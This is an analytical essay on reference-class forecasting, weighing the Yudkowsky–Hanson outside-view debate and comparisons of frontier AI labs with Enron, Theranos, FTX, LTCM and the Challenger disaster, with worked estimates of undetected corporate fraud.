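Someone who includes every member of a class can still cherry-pick the class. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, said that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when advanced AI would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require nearly identical cases. He suggested collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why we should use that class rather than predictions by people whose names end in N, and objected that Hanson would have had a good idea of what his class would show before choosing it.

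The argument resumed on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, after the user taw defended the outside view in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009). Yudkowsky commented that many such disputes end in "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Another commenter gave the example of meeting a bear, which could be classed with land mammals, most of which are harmless, or with carnivorous predators, most of which are dangerous. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so the second class is even less dangerous than the first, and suggested using animals bigger than oneself.

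taw later argued that people should dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because it belongs with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky's reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), set this class beside two others. Hanson had compared advanced AI to earlier jumps in the speed of growth, such as the inventions of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own class would contain the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution, which suggests that predicting more of the same will look foolish. Whatever happens, one of the three classes will seem in hindsight to have been the right one.

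Yudkowsky accepted the outside view in simpler cases. Suppose a student plans to finish an assignment eight days before the deadline, but made similar plans for the last three and finished them only one or two days early. It is reasonable to expect the same again and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different, because the old assignments resemble the new one as much as they resemble each other. In Yudkowsky's view, experiments on homework and Christmas shopping don't show that comparing AI to farming works equally well, or that we should stop listening to other arguments once we have made the comparison.

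Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, since he had spent years discussing Yudkowsky's other arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He suggested checking how well people had done when they used different abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a reasonable way to continue the debate, though someone would still have to decide which past uses count.

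*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by an experienced forecaster, explains why the choice is so hard to avoid. To estimate whether the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will die soon, we could look at North Korean men his age, his family, or dictators. If we kept narrowing the last class, Kim would end up as its only member, just as OpenAI did. The essay concludes that a reference class always depends on a model of the world. Someone who thinks illness is the main threat to Kim will choose a different class from someone who worries about a coup, so the inside view affects the forecast before anyone looks up a number.

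In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view". According to LessWrong's overview of the debate, *inside outside view*, his complaint was that the term had come to mean too many things. He had heard people use it for deferring to other people's conclusions, extrapolating a trend, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. These methods may all be useful, but the studies that support forecasting from similar cases don't automatically support them. Kokotajlo recommended naming the specific method instead. Yudkowsky worried that people would then call everything "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo thought that this would still help, because it invites others to ask which class the speaker is using and why it is the best one.

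One defender of the term replied that people usually make clear which kind of outside view they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would remove most of the confusion. The defender also pointed out that the complaint about tennis applies equally to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where participants predicted political events. Those questions always had many possible reference classes, but good forecasters chose among them well enough to do better than others. This is some evidence that people can choose sensibly, although the tournament questions were about much more familiar events than the arrival of superintelligence.

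The defender also gave an example of using a reference class to expose a weak argument about AI. Some people had argued that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, just as computers reached an insect's computing power. They concluded that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the human brain. But Hans Moravec had said something similar around 1990, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached insect level in the 1970s. If experts keep reporting the same milestone decades apart, their impressions of it are probably not very reliable.

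### Testing Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky later turned the idea of the barrel into a rule that using a class to predict a case is an analogy, not an outside view, if the case is less like the members of the class than they are like each other. Suppose we score companies from 0 to 100 on some relevant trait. Three companies with scores of 10, 15 and 20 differ from each other by about 7 points on average. A lab that scores 60 differs from them by 45 on average, so it doesn't belong in the class. But if the three companies score 10, 50 and 90, they differ from each other by about 53 points on average and the lab differs from them by only 30, so it does belong.

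For a new technology, the rule therefore excludes narrow classes of similar cases, but a sufficiently varied class may still qualify. A frontier lab may differ from an early airline no more than the airline differed from a drug company. But a varied class usually gives a less precise forecast, and people can abuse the rule by adding a few odd cases to a class until the one they care about fits.

The result depends on which traits we compare, and we should choose those traits to suit the kind of failure we want to predict. To predict whether a lab will mislead its investors, we might look at its finances and its board, and by those traits the lab could be a fairly ordinary fast-growing company. To predict whether it will cause human extinction by building superintelligence, the technology matters most, and no earlier company has had anything like it, so the rule is much harder to satisfy here.

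It does favor the inside view, because it sets a standard only for the outside view. A theory of how superintelligent AI will behave also relies on past experience, mostly with people and much weaker machines, and it may not hold so far from those cases. Yudkowsky partly answers this by using causal reasoning only for "weak, vague predictions", such as the prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. In the 2009 thread, taw doubted that even these predictions were better than chance. Hanson was skeptical too, and suggested collecting many past disputes and recording who had turned out to be right. That data set would be better evidence than any of the examples the two sides have exchanged.

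Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* uses the example of nuclear fission. Before anyone had produced a chain reaction, a skeptic could have classed it with other "amazing new energy sources" and given it a tiny probability. The skeptic would have been wrong, but we remember this example because fission worked. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine could also have claimed that the machine was unlike all previous ones. To know whether to make exceptions for new technologies, we would have to count the ones that failed as well.

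The argument for making an exception is still popular. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that AI is changing what individuals can achieve so much that the usual base rates no longer apply to them. This may be right, but we can't infer the new rates from the failure of the old ones. If no class passes Yudkowsky's rule, we should be less certain rather than default to the inside view. A comparison that fails the rule can still be weak evidence, as long as nobody presents it as a measured failure rate.

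### Tests for a fair list

Anyone arguing from a list of companies can make cherry-picking much harder by writing down the membership rule before looking at outcomes, such as "American companies that had raised at least a billion dollars from private investors by the end of 2015." The rule shouldn't contain words like "reckless" or "overhyped", which people tend to apply after a company has failed. It should come with a written definition of failure, so that the definition can't shift from fraud to accidents when the results come in. Ignoring outcomes completely is hard because everyone already knows what happened to Enron, so it helps if the person writing the rule doesn't know what conclusion it will serve.

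The next step is to list every case that meets the rule. Yudkowsky warned in 2005 that when there is no existing source to consult, people will remember the cases that suit their thesis. A database compiled for another purpose is therefore better than memory. It should include companies that have since disappeared, or the list will have the problem Denrell described. If there are too many cases to study, we can follow Geddes's advice and choose some at random.

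Then an opponent should be able to add cases. Suppose the original list has five companies, all of which failed, and the opponent finds twenty more that meet the rule, of which one failed. The failure rate drops from 100 percent to 24 percent (6 of 25). The author may narrow the rule to exclude some of the new companies if there is a good reason, but the narrower rule has to apply to the original five as well. The opponent should also be free to propose a different rule, since the first one may have been chosen to give a particular answer.

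Finally, we should check whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes. We could remove each case in turn, or move the threshold from a billion dollars to half a billion. If moving the threshold changes the failure rate a lot, the conclusion depends heavily on where the threshold was set. The author should also say how many rules for choosing companies they tried. If the true failure rate is 20 percent and a rule picks out five companies, the chance that at least three of them failed is only about 6 percent. But someone who tries twenty such rules, each with different companies, has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one with a majority of failures.

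A list that passes these tests is fair, but its reference class may still be irrelevant. A complete list of bakeries in Ohio would pass, but we would learn very little from it about frontier labs.

### When a hand-picked case is enough

Choosing a case for its outcome is fine when the claim is only that something can happen. If someone says that a company with brilliant engineers couldn't make a basic safety mistake, one such company that did refutes them. An organization that has run a dangerous technology safely for decades likewise refutes the claim that none can, even if it comes from studies of high reliability organizations, where researchers chose cases for their good records.

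The list of inventors in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement shows how easily a claim that something can happen can turn into a claim that it is ordinary. Max Valier's death proves that an expert can be killed by his own invention, but to show that this is ordinary, we would need some idea of how many inventors worked with comparable dangers and survived.

Hand-picked cases are also useful for learning how something happens. Geddes says that studies of selected cases are ideal for working out the details of a process and finding possible causes, but that they can't test the theories they suggest. An investigator might trace how an engineer's warning got lost on its way to the chief executive, and a lab could use that account to look for the same weakness in its own reporting. The lab can decide that this check is worth making without knowing how often warnings get lost. To claim that lost warnings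 usually cause disasters, the investigator would also have to look at companies where warnings got lost and nothing went wrong.

Some analysts also want to prepare for disasters that have no precedent. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use "Lucretius problem" to mean the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts of frontier AI systematically write and refine scenarios of catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Past disasters can supply material for these scenarios, and choosing the most instructive ones makes sense for that purpose.

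## The argument from corporate fraud

Comparisons between frontier labs and fraudulent companies usually rest on three premises:

1. Enron, Theranos and FTX were celebrated companies that deceived outsiders.
2. They had certain features in common, such as leaders who ignored or punished critics.
3. Frontier labs have the same features.

The conclusion is that we should distrust what the labs say about safety. Juries convicted leaders of all three companies, so the first premise is secure. The other two are harder to establish. Even if they are true, the conclusion follows only if the shared features are more common among fraudulent companies than among honest ones, which a likelihood ratio measures.

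### What the three companies hid

According to PBS's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of 'Honest Services' Law* (2010), Enron collapsed because it had lied about its earnings to inflate its share price. Jeffrey Skilling resigned in August 2001 after six months as chief executive, and Enron declared bankruptcy less than four months later. According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Skilling*, he sold a large block of shares in September, allegedly because he knew how bad the company's finances were. In 2006 a jury convicted him on 19 counts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Skilling v. United States*, the Supreme Court later held that he had received a fair trial, but that one of the laws prosecutors had used covers only bribery and kickbacks.

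Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen should have found the accounting problems, its board approved obvious conflicts of interest, and some employees raised concerns. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, nevertheless credit the discovery to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. The press usually calls Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, the whistleblower. But the paper credits whoever started the chain of events that exposed the fraud, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales think the scandal was already emerging when she became known, so they don't credit her.

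Theranos claimed that it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Judge Nguyen (2025), in *USA v. Holmes*, summarizes the evidence against its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani. Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on its own device, the Edison. It ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. During demonstrations, important guests sat in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be testing their blood but was running a "null protocol", while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

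One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had claimed $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense, but the company's controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 and 2013. Holmes admitted putting the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on reports that praised the technology. Representatives of those companies testified that they had not validated the technology or authorized the use of their logos.

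Employees told Holmes and Balwani that the Edison kept failing quality checks, but the two dismissed the concerns or shifted the blame. Pfizer's representative had also found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive, and Pfizer did no meaningful business with the company after 2008. The public found out in late 2015, when journalists reported on the laboratory's problems. Around the same time, federal inspectors made an unannounced visit and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A jury convicted Holmes on four counts involving investors and acquitted her on those involving patients. The appeals court upheld her convictions and Balwani's, and its *Order and Amended Opinion* by Nguyen (2025) left that result unchanged. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's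 Conviction Challenge*.

Customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX believed it was keeping their money safe. Its co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive, had written "special privileges" into its code. These let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled, draw on a $65 billion line of credit from the exchange. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Judge Parker, 2026) describes how Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda and elsewhere, and spent it on investments, political donations and real estate while assuring the public that the money was safe.

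Much of the evidence came from a small inner circle that included Wang, Alameda's head Caroline Ellison, and FTX's head of engineering Nishad Singh. Many outsiders had worked for the company without exposing the fraud. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), from the bankruptcy case, covers about twenty law firms and three auditors, though working for FTX doesn't mean that they knew about it. On November 2, 2022, a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, and an appeals court affirmed the judgment in June 2026.

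### Winecoff's four warning signs

Winecoff compares AI companies with Enron on four points. The first is that Enron didn't practice its stated values, which its 1998 annual report listed as respect, integrity, communication and excellence. Many technology companies have likewise published principles for responsible AI, which will do little unless someone works out what a word like "fairness" requires of a particular team. Enron's leaders also ignored or punished employees who questioned the accounts. AI companies have had public conflicts with their own ethics researchers, and Winecoff adds that staff can lose out even without open retaliation if promotions depend only on work on the main products.

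Her third point is that Enron had captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron paid the firm $25 million in 2000 alone, and the two companies' employees celebrated birthdays and went on vacation together. AI companies can now hire outside evaluators, but the field has no common professional standards, so a company could choose one that doesn't look very hard. The last warning sign is insularity. Enron's executives shared a free-market ideology that influenced hiring, promotion and company retreats, which featured high-risk sports. Winecoff thinks this shared ideology stopped them from seeing how vulnerable the company was.

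If these are general signs of fraud, they should also appear at Theranos and FTX. The treatment of critics fits best. At Theranos, Holmes and Balwani dismissed warnings from the laboratory. Fortune (2023) describes similar behavior at FTX, based on a report by the managers who took over after the bankruptcy. After Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's American arm, complained about the management structure and other problems, the company cut his bonus drastically and a senior in-house lawyer told him to apologize to Bankman-Fried. He refused, and later resigned.

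The examiner found that FTX had also paid six whistleblowers more than $25 million, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024). DL News reports that one, an executive at the American arm, had accused the company of misleading regulators and investors, and settled for more than $16 million. The report didn't name the executive, and Harrison denied receiving such a payment. A company can therefore keep critics quiet without visibly mistreating them.

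The other signs fit less well. Insularity took a different form in each company. Holmes and Balwani were a couple, and Bankman-Fried had known Wang for fifteen years and been his college roommate. At Enron, Winecoff worried about a shared ideology. The captured auditor is particular to Enron, since Theranos got its false endorsements by using other companies' logos without permission. These problems also need different remedies. An investor could have exposed the misuse of the logos by calling Pfizer, but Arthur Andersen would only have reassured a caller about Enron. Lofty values tell us very little, because so many honest companies announce them.

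There is better evidence that auditors have a reason to stay quiet even when they have no personal ties to their clients. Dyck and colleagues found that about 5 percent of large American companies changed auditors in a normal year. That rose to 14 or 15 percent when a fraud came to light that the auditor hadn't exposed, and to 50 percent when the auditor had exposed it. In the latter case, the company usually made the decision itself. The auditors who exposed fraud didn't gain a significant number of new clients to make up for the ones they lost.

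This gives Winecoff's third point some support beyond Enron. But nearly all listed companies, honest or not, pay their own auditors, so the arrangement doesn't help us tell which are fraudulent. It is mainly a reason to put less weight on a clean audit.

### Who exposes fraud

Journalists helped expose all three companies, but they play a smaller part in ordinary cases. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed each one. People or organizations outside the company's management exposed 152 of them. Of these, employees exposed 17 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American financial markets, 7 percent.

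When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent. A reporter has more to gain from exposing a famous company, so someone who learns about fraud from Enron, Theranos and FTX will probably overestimate how much of it the press finds.

Employees often have the information already, but speaking up can end their careers. In 82 percent of the cases where employees identified themselves, they said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse. Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to speak up. American law gives whistleblowers between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers when a company has cheated it. This is especially relevant in health care, where employees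 exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in all other industries.

Health care may differ in other ways, although the result held up when the researchers controlled for several of them. After Enron and the other scandals, auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent, but the researchers found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. A lab's promise not to retaliate may therefore matter less than whether its employees gain anything by reporting a problem to outsiders.

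### Whether calm employees are evidence of safety

People also use Enron in a second argument, about the staff of AI companies. In one online exchange, a commenter pointed out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have families and would die along with everyone else in a catastrophe. So would their employees, who numbered almost 2,000 at the time. The commenter reasoned that no amount of money could make up for that, so most of them must believe things will be fine.

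The other commenter thought that a large group can do something that each member half knows to be wrong, especially when the work brings prestige and access to powerful people. The commenter then asked whether Enron's roughly 25,000 employees had thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that the company was fraudulent and would collapse.

We have no survey to answer this, but the employees' losses are a clue. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and wiped out employees' retirement savings, according to LexPlug's *Skilling v. United States*. Some employees may have been unable to sell their shares, but people who expected a bankruptcy would presumably have tried to get their savings out. Enron's staff had a strong reason to care whether the company was sound, but that didn't tell them what was in the accounts. If 98 percent of employees are calm at an honest company and 95 percent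 at a fraudulent one, finding a calm employee is almost no evidence of which kind of company it is.

The reply about shared harm works better for leaders, who know more. Skilling could sell his Enron shares before the bankruptcy, but a lab's chief executive couldn't escape human extinction. A chief executive who was sure that the next model would kill everyone would have no selfish reason to build it. The fact that leaders keep building models is therefore good evidence that most of them don't expect to die from their own work, but they could sincerely believe this and be wrong.

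Even people who know they are heading for trouble don't always stop. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign from FTX because he knew he was taking part in something "heinously criminal", but he helped to conceal where its political donations came from. He could hope that nobody would find out. Someone working on a dangerous model might similarly hope that the danger is exaggerated, or that a colleague will deal with it.

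The people who ran Enron's fraud hid it from the rest of the staff, whereas people debate the dangers of AI in public, as the first commenter noted. AI researchers who feel calm have therefore at least heard the case for worrying, so their opinion should count for more than that of an Enron employee who had never seen the accounts. However, a few people at Enron knew for certain that there was fraud, while nobody at a lab knows whether superintelligence would be safe.

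The staff are also not a random sample. Suppose half of all AI researchers are alarmed about the technology, and an alarmed researcher is a quarter as likely as a calm one to work at a frontier lab. Then only 20 percent of the labs' researchers would be alarmed, even if working there had changed nobody's mind. And some insiders aren't calm. Dario Amodei's range for the probability of a civilization-scale disaster starts at 10 percent, the figure the second commenter asked about. We would learn more from employees' reasons, and from what they have tested, than from how many of them seem relaxed.

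### How much fraud nobody finds

Lists of scandals leave out the frauds that nobody discovers. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how many there are. Let F mean that a company is committing fraud. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) / Pr(caught | F).

The top of the fraction is the share of companies whose frauds come to light, which we can observe. The bottom is the detection likelihood, the chance that an existing fraud comes to light. We can't observe this directly, because it depends on how many frauds nobody found.

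The collapse of Arthur Andersen provided a way to estimate it. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of Andersen's former clients. The researchers compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

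Write A for former Andersen clients and O for other companies. Then

Pr(F and caught | O) / Pr(F and caught | A) = [Pr(caught | F, O) × Pr(F | O)] / [Pr(caught | F, A) × Pr(F | A)].

The method assumes that the two groups were equally likely to have committed fraud, so Pr(F | O) and Pr(F | A) cancel out. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so Pr(caught | F, A) equals 1. The right side then reduces to Pr(caught | F, O), the detection likelihood under normal scrutiny. For example, if frauds came to light at 6 percent of Andersen's former clients and 2 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

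Two comparisons support the first assumption, though it may seem odd given Andersen's reputation. On eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients never looked worse than the other group. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest.

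The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since even a suspicious auditor misses some fraud. If some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden, the true detection likelihood is lower than the estimate and there is more fraud than the researchers calculated. Greater vigilance toward all companies after Enron would also make their estimate of fraud too low, because it would narrow the gap in detection between the two groups.

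The likelihood of detection depended on the kind of misconduct. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors had exposed, 0.34 for misstated accounts that companies later had to correct, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. The researchers preferred to pool the first two categories, because new auditors were most likely to find these problems. The pooled figure is 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three go undetected.

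In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of the companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives about 10 percent, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. The same calculation suggests that 41 percent of companies were misreporting their accounts in an average year, excluding clerical errors. Dyck et al. warn that not all of these companies were misreporting severely, since the data includes minor problems.

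The 10 percent figure combines a count of one kind of fraud with a detection likelihood estimated from other kinds. If we use the detection likelihood of 0.47 for securities fraud in general, the answer is about 7 percent. The researchers prefer the lower likelihood because securities fraud includes failing to tell investors about other wrongdoing, such as the price fixing at the auction house Sotheby's, and a new auditor would find that hard to discover. Several studies using other methods also put the share of companies engaged in fraud or manipulation at between 10 and 18 percent. But the interval from 7 to 14 percent reflects only the uncertainty in the pooled detection likelihood, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

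The 10 percent figure has other limitations as a guide to AI companies. All the cases it counts are alleged frauds that ended in a settlement, usually without any admission of guilt. The paper excludes weak lawsuits, partly by requiring a settlement of at least $3 million, but it can't establish intent to deceive. The data covers large listed companies around 2000, and the paper doesn't show whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later reduced fraud. The rate also changes with the economy. The same method gives about 15 percent for 2000 and 2001, at the end of the dot-com boom, and 7 percent for 2004 and 2005. If investment booms encourage fraud, the higher figure may be more relevant to AI.

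Of the three famous companies, only Enron could have been in this data set, because Theranos and FTX weren't listed on a stock exchange. The base rate therefore comes from a population that excludes two of the best-known examples. Among smaller listed companies, the likelihood of detecting securities fraud was only 0.29, so a private startup might be able to hide fraud more easily than a large public company, but the researchers didn't study private firms.

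### From one year to ten

It is tempting to turn the 10 percent into a forecast for a decade. If a company has a 90 percent chance of being honest each year, its chance of committing at least one fraud in ten years seems to be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

This overstates the risk, because the 10 percent is the share of companies committing fraud in a given year, including those that started earlier. A company that commits fraud for three years counts three times, and the formula treats each year as a new case.

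Dyck and colleagues counted 241 securities frauds that lasted a total of 464 years, or about 1.9 years each. If 10 percent of companies are committing fraud at any time and each fraud lasts 1.9 years, then about 5.2 percent of companies start one each year. For a ten-year forecast, we can count everyone who is committing fraud in the first year and then only the new cases in the other nine:

1 − 0.9 × 0.948^9 ≈ 0.44.

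Even 44 percent may be too high. Frauds that nobody finds could last much longer than the ones in the data. The Japanese company Olympus hid a large investment loss for about 20 years. If the average fraud lasts four years, about 2.5 percent of companies start one each year, and the ten-year figure drops to 28 percent. Repeat offenders would lower it further. In the extreme case where the same tenth of companies commits fraud every year, a randomly chosen company has only a 10 percent chance of committing fraud during the decade.

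The annual figure is therefore compatible with a ten-year risk of 10 to 65 percent, and roughly 30 to 45 percent seems most plausible for large listed companies of that period. At that rate, it would not be very surprising if one of the larger labs turned out to have misled its investors. This is not a forecast that a lab will lie about safety in particular.

### What carries over to safety claims

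Fraud requires intent, unlike an accident. Bankman-Fried in effect described FTX's failure as a kind of accident, testifying that he hadn't defrauded anyone and that his biggest mistake was not creating a dedicated risk management team. He also said he believed Alameda had enough assets to repay the customers. As Parker explains, this wouldn't have been a defense even if it were true, because the crime was taking the money by deception, whether or not he expected anyone to lose money in the end.

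This distinction matters a great deal in court, but less to someone who has to rely on a safety claim. One patient testified that Theranos had told her she had HIV, but two later tests showed that she didn't. Her result was just as wrong whether the company had lied about the accuracy of its tests or believed they were accurate. A lab that wrongly believes its model is safe may cause as much harm as one that hides a bad test result.

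Honest mistakes can matter more than dishonesty. Suppose that 80 percent of new models are safe, and that honest labs never report a problem with a safe one. If one lab in ten always announces that its model is safe, regardless of its test results, and the other labs have perfect tests, then about 2 percent of the models announced as safe are dangerous. If instead every lab is honest but the tests miss half of the dangerous models, the figure is 11 percent. With both problems it is 12 percent, so in this example improving the tests would help much more than eliminating dishonesty.

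Fraud matters more if the labs with dangerous models are the ones most likely to lie. If half of them do, 11 percent of the models announced as safe are dangerous, even with perfect tests. Theranos shows that this can happen, since it faked a demonstration because its device didn't work. The argument from fraud is therefore strongest when a lab has discovered a serious problem and would lose a lot of money by admitting it.

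The finding that most frauds go undetected may be more useful than the fraud rate itself. People who know about a problem at an AI company may also have reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders may lack the access to find it. If so, a short list of known incidents doesn't show that there have been few incidents. But we can't just multiply the number of known AI accidents by three. Financial fraud leaves traces in accounts that a new auditor can check, and at least one person always knows about it. A flaw in a model may go unnoticed by everyone at the company, in which case paying whistleblowers can't reveal it. Other failures will be easier to detect than fraud because they affect outsiders who can report them.

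To estimate how many safety failures go undetected, we would need something like the Andersen experiment for AI. A regulator could thoroughly inspect randomly chosen labs or models and compare the number of serious problems found there with the number that emerge elsewhere. Because there are so few labs, this method would work better for models or individual incidents than for whole companies. The result would be a minimum, as it was for fraud, because it would exclude any problems the inspectors missed.

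## The argument from failures of highly talented organizations

Some people compare frontier labs to organizations that employed some of the best people in their fields and failed without stealing from anyone. The usual examples are Long-Term Capital Management, NASA and the American nuclear weapons program. Frontier labs also hire exceptional researchers. People who cite these cases may be making the weak claim that brilliant staff don't guarantee safety or the strong claim that brilliant staff make failure more likely.

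Let F stand for a serious failure and T for having exceptionally talented staff. The weak claim says only that P(F | T) is greater than zero, so a single case can establish it. The strong claim says that

P(F | T) > P(F | not T)

among organizations that attempt the same kind of work. A list of talented organizations that failed is selection on the outcome, so it tells us nothing about the right-hand side. The cases can still show how talent might contribute to a failure.

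### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund founded in 1994. Its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1997. The fund returned about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20 percent in 1997, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its investments as large as before.

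It could do this because it had bought most of them with borrowed money. At the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times the capital it had started the year with. At that ratio, a 4 percent fall in the assets' value wipes out the capital. Most hedge funds that reported to the regulator held assets worth less than twice their capital.

LTCM was mainly betting that the extra return investors demanded for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink from its unusually high level. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and the extra return rose instead. LTCM's risk models relied on data from calmer years, when its bets in different markets seemed largely unrelated.

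Suppose a fund makes ten bets of equal size. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √10, or about 3.2, times that of a single bet. If all ten win or lose together, it is 10 times as large. A fund that assumes independence in the second case therefore underestimates its typical gains and losses by a factor of about three. LTCM also held positions that were too large to sell quickly without driving prices down further.

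The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving it with $2.3 billion. By late September it was days away from a possible default. Fourteen financial firms that stood to lose money if it defaulted put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund.

LTCM establishes the weak claim and gives some support to the strong one. The fund told its lenders and trading partners very little about its risks. The Working Group found that they accepted this partly because of "the stature of its principals", along with the fund's past returns and their own hopes of profiting from the relationship. As a result, nobody outside the fund effectively limited how much it borrowed. Lenders and trading partners might have asked more questions of a less distinguished group.

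But other firms, including some of LTCM's creditors, had also relied on models that underestimated the chance of severe losses. The case therefore gives some reason to think that a reputation for brilliance weakens outside checks, but little reason to think that brilliant people build worse models.

### Challenger and the estimates of shuttle risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage these seals. Shortly before the flight, they warned against launching in weather much colder than at any earlier launch.

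The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials had reasoned about the damage. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its design has already failed.

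NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, based partly on data from a similar material. Some measurements were double the predicted value, and others were half of it. A formula like this takes expertise to produce, and it can look more reassuring than it should.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

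The two sides partly disagreed about the reference class. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each shuttle had two boosters, the risk of a booster failure per flight was about double the risk per rocket.

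NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". It was reasonable to expect more care with a crewed rocket, but there were so few data on them that the officials had to supply the failure rate from their own judgment. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an earlier study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

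The engineers didn't agree with one another either. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the probability of the shuttle's main engines failing at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Skilled people who had studied the same engines differed by a factor of at least 100, so the case doesn't simply show that engineers judged the risk well and managers judged it badly.

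The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia, which is a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of exactly two losses would have been

(135 × 134 / 2) × 0.01² × 0.99^133 ≈ 0.24.

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability would have been about one in a million, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the engineers' figure is roughly 260,000.

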